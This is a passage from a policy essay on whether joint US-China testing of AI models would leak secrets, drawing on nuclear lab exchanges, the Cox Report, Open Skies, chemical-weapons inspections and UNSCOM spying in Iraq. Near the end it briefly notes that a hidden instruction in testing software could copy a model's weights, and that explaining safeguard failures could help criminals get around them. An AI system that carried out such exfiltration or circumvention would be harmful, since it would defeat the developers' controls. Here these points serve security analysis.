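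China already knows that American laboratories hold much stronger models than they sell. A joint test could show China how good those models are at hacking. That information would be extremely valuable, and Washington has every reason to refuse to share it. If Washington refused, Beijing would have to prepare for the worst case. It could do some of that without access to any American model, by repairing known flaws and searching its own networks with the best Chinese models.

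## What did earlier inspections and scientific exchanges give away?

Governments argued about how much inspections and scientific visits would reveal long before AI, and in several cases enough information has since become public to judge their claims. In the closest precedent, scientists from American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories visited each other, with interruptions, from the late 1970s until 1999. That year a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of using such contacts, as well as spies, to obtain American nuclear secrets.

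### What Americans saw in China

Danny Stillman, who ran the intelligence division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, got much of his information by asking for it. In 1988 he asked a visiting Chinese physicist, Yang Fujia, whether China had a burst reactor, a machine that imitates the radiation from a nuclear explosion. Yang said it did and pointed to its location on a map, far from the weapons sites the Americans knew about. When Stillman asked if he could visit, Yang told him to send a CV and a list of anything else he would like to see.

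Stillman made nine trips between 1990 and 1999. *The Man Inside China's Bomb Labs* (Coll, 2001) reports that he saw nearly all of China's secret nuclear weapons facilities, collected the names of more than 2,000 scientists who worked at them, and briefed American intelligence after every trip.

The visits also made some of the data Americans already had more useful. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, gives an example in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director, visited the Chinese test site at Lop Nur in 1982 and took home some rock that the drillers had brought up, which Los Alamos then analysed. American instruments could already record the shaking from Chinese tests, but how strongly a bomb shakes the ground depends on the rock around it. The samples could therefore improve estimates of the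 size of both past and future tests.

Even the depth of a hole could be informative. To keep an explosion underground, the Chinese used the rule

depth in metres = 120 × (yield in kilotons)^(1/3)

where a kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of TNT. Robert Daniel, who was in charge of intelligence at the US Energy Department, told Coll that he had watched the Chinese prepare to lower a bomb into a 600-metre hole. By this rule, the hole was deep enough for about 125 kilotons. An American who knew the depth and the rule could estimate the largest explosion the Chinese were planning before it happened. In an AI test, the amount of computing the hosts set aside could give visitors a similar hint about the size of the model.

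But the hosts still decided what the Americans learned. In October 1994 Hecker and four colleagues visited China's main weapons laboratory, in Mianyang, where its head, Hu Side, joined them. That same week, the laboratory exploded a bomb at Lop Nur, and Hecker did not know about it at the time. The test demonstrated ideas for more advanced warheads, which later enabled China to build missiles that carry several warheads each. A team testing one Chinese AI model could just as easily miss a more important one that was finishing training in the same building.

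The United States learned so much from these visits partly because it had known very little beforehand. American visitors to a Chinese AI company would know much more at the start, since they can already download most of its models.

### What China learned from the contacts

Stillman thought the United States gained more from the exchanges than the other side did. Gary Schmitt, a former White House intelligence analyst, disagreed. He told Coll that you could not take part in such scientific exchanges without "showing your hand". Sceptics like him also thought the United States gave away more because its weapons programme was ahead.

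Two incidents support him. In 1985 Peter Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, answered Chinese scientists' questions about a classified way of creating tiny nuclear explosions with lasers, and drew diagrams for them. He pleaded guilty in 1997. The House committee also described an official exchange in which Chinese scientists pressed an American for help with a problem related to nuclear weapons. The American knew the answer was secret and offered an analogy instead, then saw at once that they had understood it.

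An AI tester could make the same mistake by asking a Chinese engineer, "How long did you let it run?" That hint might be more useful than the nuclear one, because the engineer could try it that afternoon, while weapons designers often needed a nuclear explosion to find out whether an idea worked. China carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States.

Visitors could also give something away without speaking. Chinese scientists sometimes showed Americans the inside of a device to see how they reacted, since a facial expression might confirm or cast doubt on a year's work.

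Hecker thinks that Chinese scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories attracted good people, ran experiments and checked their computer models against the results, more than they wanted the designs of particular weapons. He argues that knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful indefinitely, while facts about one weapon soon go out of date. China later rebuilt its weapons programme along similar lines, and he gives much of the credit to scientists who had returned from American universities and laboratories.

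If Hecker is right, a review limited to classified facts would have missed the most valuable thing China learned. China may not learn much of this kind from a short AI test, because many Chinese AI researchers have already studied or worked in the United States and so know how American laboratories operate.

In the 1990s the US government tightly controlled the exchanges with China. A group from several government departments approved every subject, such as the protection of nuclear materials or ways of checking a ban on nuclear tests. Marco Di Capua's chapter in *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999) describes the other precautions. Chinese visitors stayed out of classified areas except the director's office, which they entered for reasons of protocol. Americans who went to China travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and reported to counterintelligence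 officers when they got home. Even at its peak, the programme paid for the equivalent of only two full-time scientists at each of three laboratories.

Di Capua worked on Chinese affairs at one of those laboratories, so he had a reason to defend the programme. He writes that its discussions never came close to anything that could help China's weapons. Hecker, who had wanted a freer exchange, complains that Los Alamos lost its close ties with Chinese weapons scientists because of the controls. Both may be right, since rules that kept the discussion to safe subjects reduced what each side could learn about the other's weapons.

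### Could anyone tell where the secrets came from?

The House committee, led by Christopher Cox, published its findings in May 1999. The Cox Report charged that China had stolen information on seven American warheads, including every type then deployed on long-range missiles, and had saved years of work. The best evidence was a Chinese document that a man had brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained details of the W-88, the most advanced warhead on American submarines. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent him, though its analysts still thought the American design information in the document was genuine.

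The intelligence agencies had already made a damage assessment, which outside experts had reviewed. The public findings, in the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), confirm that China obtained classified information by espionage and that this information "probably accelerated" its work on future weapons by helping it avoid less promising designs. But the statement also attributes China's progress to contact with American and other foreign scientists, conferences and publications, leaks to the media, declassified information and China's own research, and concludes, "The relative contribution of each cannot be determined."

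Even with secret intelligence and help from American weapons designers, the investigators could not tell how much China had learned from visitors, how much it had learned from spies, and how much it had worked out for itself. They listed contact with scientists as one of the sources, so the finding doesn't clear the exchanges, but it doesn't show that they did serious harm either. Officials who want to know how many months an AI test would save a Chinese developer are likewise unlikely to get a precise answer, even after the test.

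Johnston and colleagues criticised the Cox Report for not showing how much China had discovered by itself or read in public sources, or whether the stolen information was good enough to build a new warhead without further testing. John Spratt, a member of the committee that produced the report, also thought that some of its claims would not survive scrutiny, partly because the committee had worked in haste. According to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he objected to the report's sweeping opening charge about stolen designs.

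The dispute continues. Hecker cites a 2025 history of China's nuclear tests by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang as evidence that Chinese designers used American information to improve their own designs rather than to copy American warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, replies that Zhang's history of warhead development stops in 1996. The institute worries that China may also have stolen the computer programs American designers used to simulate explosions, which could have helped China develop better weapons through small secret tests after 1996.

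Those programs are the part of the case most like AI, because a thief can copy them. American designers told Johnston and colleagues that the programs would not be enough to produce a new weapon. They suited particular users and relied on measurements that were valid only for limited purposes. China would also have needed bomb material, factories and probably more nuclear tests. A stolen AI model would need much less, because anyone with enough chips could run it immediately. But newer models may overtake a stolen one within a year, whereas a warhead design can stay useful for decades.

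### Helping a rival find a fault

The committee was originally investigating satellites, and that part of its work bears more directly on safety testing. In the 1990s, American companies launched satellites on Chinese rockets, several of which failed. After a 1996 failure, Chinese engineers blamed a part of the guidance system, but some of the flight data did not fit their explanation. A review committee chaired by an employee of Loral, the satellite's American maker, suggested a different fault in the same unit. The suggestion turned out to be correct, and the Chinese fixed the fault.

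Loral had sent China the preliminary report without first getting government approval. It later paid a $14 million fine, and another satellite maker, Hughes, paid $32 million over its own dealings with China. The Cox committee argued that the correction could also make Chinese missiles more reliable. Johnston and colleagues thought this possible but unlikely, because a satellite launcher and a mobile missile operate in different conditions. They were unsure whether the Chinese would have found the fault by themselves. They suggested that China might benefit most in future from the example of a rigorous and honest investigation.

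A joint AI test could have the same effect. If American testers told a Chinese developer why its model kept failing at long tasks, the developer could fix the fault and make the model more capable. The improvement would also be more likely than the rocket repair to carry over to military work, because the developer could use the same model for civilian and military work. Testers would reveal less if they reported only that a model failed, without explaining why. But the developer needs the explanation when the failure is dangerous, such as a safeguard that criminals can get around.

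### What ending the exchanges cost

After the Cox Report, China cut off contact with the American weapons laboratories, and most people in Washington were glad. In the early 2000s both sides considered starting again. The Chinese general in charge, Qian Shaojun, wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". The US official responsible, Linton Brooks, told Hecker that he could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial". The letter never went out, and the laboratories never resumed the exchange.

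Nobody had worked out whether the benefits of the exchanges outweighed their risks. The Cox committee complained that the government had never properly weighed the two, and Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, made the same complaint about the committee.

The public also heard much more about the losses than the gains. The House committee published hundreds of pages about stolen secrets, while US agencies blocked Stillman's memoir of what he had seen in China. The CIA eventually objected to about 15% of the manuscript, according to the Federation of American Scientists. There may have been good reasons to keep some of it secret, but the result was a lopsided debate. The same could happen with AI, because a company would probably complain about a leak, while an intelligence agency would hesitate to reveal what it learned from a test.

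The United States lost one of its few views into the Chinese programme, but China had another partner in Russia. According to Hecker, Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories had been cooperating since 1992, mostly on science relevant to nuclear weapons, and were still doing so in 2020.

The same thing had happened with permissive action links, the safety locks for nuclear weapons. Chinese scientists asked Agnew for help with them in 1982, and they asked Stillman on every trip. They wanted an older version, from which they would have learned little about how to defeat the locks on American bombs. Washington refused, and Coll reports that by the mid-1990s China had turned to Russia for the technology.

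Sharing an outdated version is a sensible way to limit disclosure if the old version still works. An old lock can keep a modern bomb from exploding, but a two-year-old AI safeguard may be useless against current ways of getting around it. American developers could still share the general method, and they have often published much of it already.

### Limits built into the instruments

Treaties can also limit what inspectors learn by restricting their equipment. The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory and photograph it. The treaty allowed only sensors that were commercially available to all members, and it limited how much detail each sensor could show.

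| Sensor | Finest detail allowed |
|---|---|
| Still cameras | 30 cm |
| Video cameras | 30 cm |
| Infrared scanners | 50 cm |
| Radar | 3 m |

In a picture that shows details down to 30 cm, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck but cannot make out much about the tank. Other members examined the aircraft and sensors in advance and calculated the minimum height at which each camera would stay within the 30 cm limit. Flying higher made the pictures less detailed, so a camera that showed details of 30 cm from 2,000 metres would show only 60 cm from 4,000. Officers from the country below flew on board, and every member could obtain copies of the pictures.

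American military officials came to think Russia gained too much. In March 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that the flights gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and other infrastructure. He was concerned about how much data the Russians could collect and what they could do with it afterwards. Russia was then replacing film cameras with digital ones, which the treaty allowed.

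Defenders of the treaty replied that Russia already had spy satellites and could buy pictures nearly as good. An American company had launched a satellite in 2014 that could show details of about 31 cm. This reply is strong on detail, but it does not fully answer Stewart, because an aircraft can fly under clouds and follow a chosen route, while a satellite passes over at times that the people below can predict. The public had no comparison of the pictures Russia took with those it already had, so it could not tell how much these advantages mattered.

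The Open Skies Treaty may have told the United States little that it didn't already know, because American satellites took better pictures than the treaty's aircraft. Allies without satellites had more to gain from the flights. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, accusing Russia of restricting some flights and using the pictures from its own to choose targets. Russia left a year later.

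A similar limit on an AI test would be harder to define. A picture with 30 cm detail cannot show the serial number on a tank, however skilled the analyst. A cap on the number of queries would not limit what testers could learn as firmly, because a few well-chosen queries can reveal a great deal. A new model can also make an agreed limit obsolete within months, whereas commercial satellites took more than twenty years after the treaty was signed in 1992 to reach roughly the detail it allowed.

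In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare ways of checking a treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. In one method, they buried a cable near the bomb, timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it, and estimated the size of the explosion from that. The cable could also have picked up signals that revealed something about the bomb's design, so the later rules for such measurements let the host fit devices that blocked those signals.

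That approach works because the size of an explosion is a single number that inspectors can measure without seeing the bomb's design. An AI model's hacking skill can also be expressed as a score, but visitors can't check the score without seeing the attacks it is based on.

### Chemical plants and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sends international inspectors into private factories, so it is a useful comparison for tests at AI companies. Opponents in the US Senate feared that the inspectors would steal trade secrets. But the main association of American chemical manufacturers supported the treaty, having helped work out how the inspections would protect its members.

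The treaty deals with this through rules called managed access. In the most intrusive kind of inspection, which one country can demand of another, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also have the inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. If it keeps them from seeing something, it must make every reasonable effort to show them in another way that it isn't hiding a violation.

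Chemical analysis has a similar restriction. Inspectors can set their instruments to compare a sample with a list of relevant chemicals and report only the matches. They would learn whether a tank contained nerve agent but not the recipe for a new pesticide. The Senate also barred samples collected in the United States from being sent to foreign laboratories.

Inspectors have visited thousands of industrial sites since then, and no case of a trade secret stolen this way has become widely known. That is encouraging, but a company might not notice such a theft, or might keep quiet about it. Almost all these visits were also routine inspections of declared plants. No country demanded the more intrusive kind in the treaty's first 25 years, so the strictest rules have hardly been tested in practice.

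The inspectors' headquarters in The Hague was also a target. In April 2018 Dutch authorities caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car parked next to the building, with equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The officers were probably more interested in the inspectors' investigations of chemical attacks than in pesticides. But a body that kept the results of American and Chinese AI tests would attract the same kind of spying, including from countries that took no part in the tests.

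The duty to offer an alternative would work well for AI. If a Chinese host refused to let American testers read a model's reasoning, for example, it might have to let them run more tasks instead. A list like the one for chemicals would work less well. An inspector can look for a known nerve agent and ignore everything else, but nobody can list all the dangerous things a new model might do. Testers who reported only matches with a fixed list would protect the host's secrets but could miss an unlisted danger. Inspections every few years are useful for factories, which take years to build and are hard to change in secret, but a developer may replace a model within months of a test.

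### Spying under cover of inspection in Iraq

The objectors' strongest historical example is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes. Iraq complained for years that the inspectors were spies. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence officers had worked under cover in the inspection teams, and unnamed US officials confirmed it.

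The Washington Post gave the most detailed account that March. UNSCOM watched Iraqi factories through remote cameras, which sent their pictures to Baghdad by radio. According to the newspaper, some of the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence agents, and hidden antennas in the equipment picked up Iraqi military communications. This went on for about three years, reportedly without the knowledge of UNSCOM's leaders.

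UNSCOM itself also eavesdropped, with help from several governments, to find out where Iraq was hiding weapons. The Iraqi units suspected of hiding them also guarded President Saddam Hussein. The same radios could carry conversations about moving documents and about moving the president, so even an honest search for weapons produced information that would help someone plan an attack. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and the targets included some of these units. Critics suspected that information from the inspections had been used to choose the targets.

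UNSCOM was easy to exploit for spying because it depended on governments, above all the American one, for staff, technology and intelligence. China would have reason to remember this if American officials arrived with their own testing equipment. But Iraq had lost a war and could not lawfully refuse the inspections. The host of a voluntary AI test could turn away any visitor or machine it did not trust, and a careful host would keep the visitors' software off its main network.

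But software makes some of this spying easier. The antennas in Iraq had to be near the right transmitters and work for years, whereas a hidden instruction in a testing program might need only one open connection to copy a model's weights. The host could not get them back.

The United States also lost a source of information because of the spying. Inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing in December 1998, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. Without regular inspections, American intelligence agencies had much less evidence about Iraqi weapons, and their main claims before the 2003 invasion proved wrong.

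The prospect of losing access might deter a spy less in an AI test. One copy of the weights of a model like Mythos could be worth more to China than several years of further tests. A copy of a model already on sale would be worth less, and if newer models soon overtook it, China might have given up future tests for a few months' advantage.
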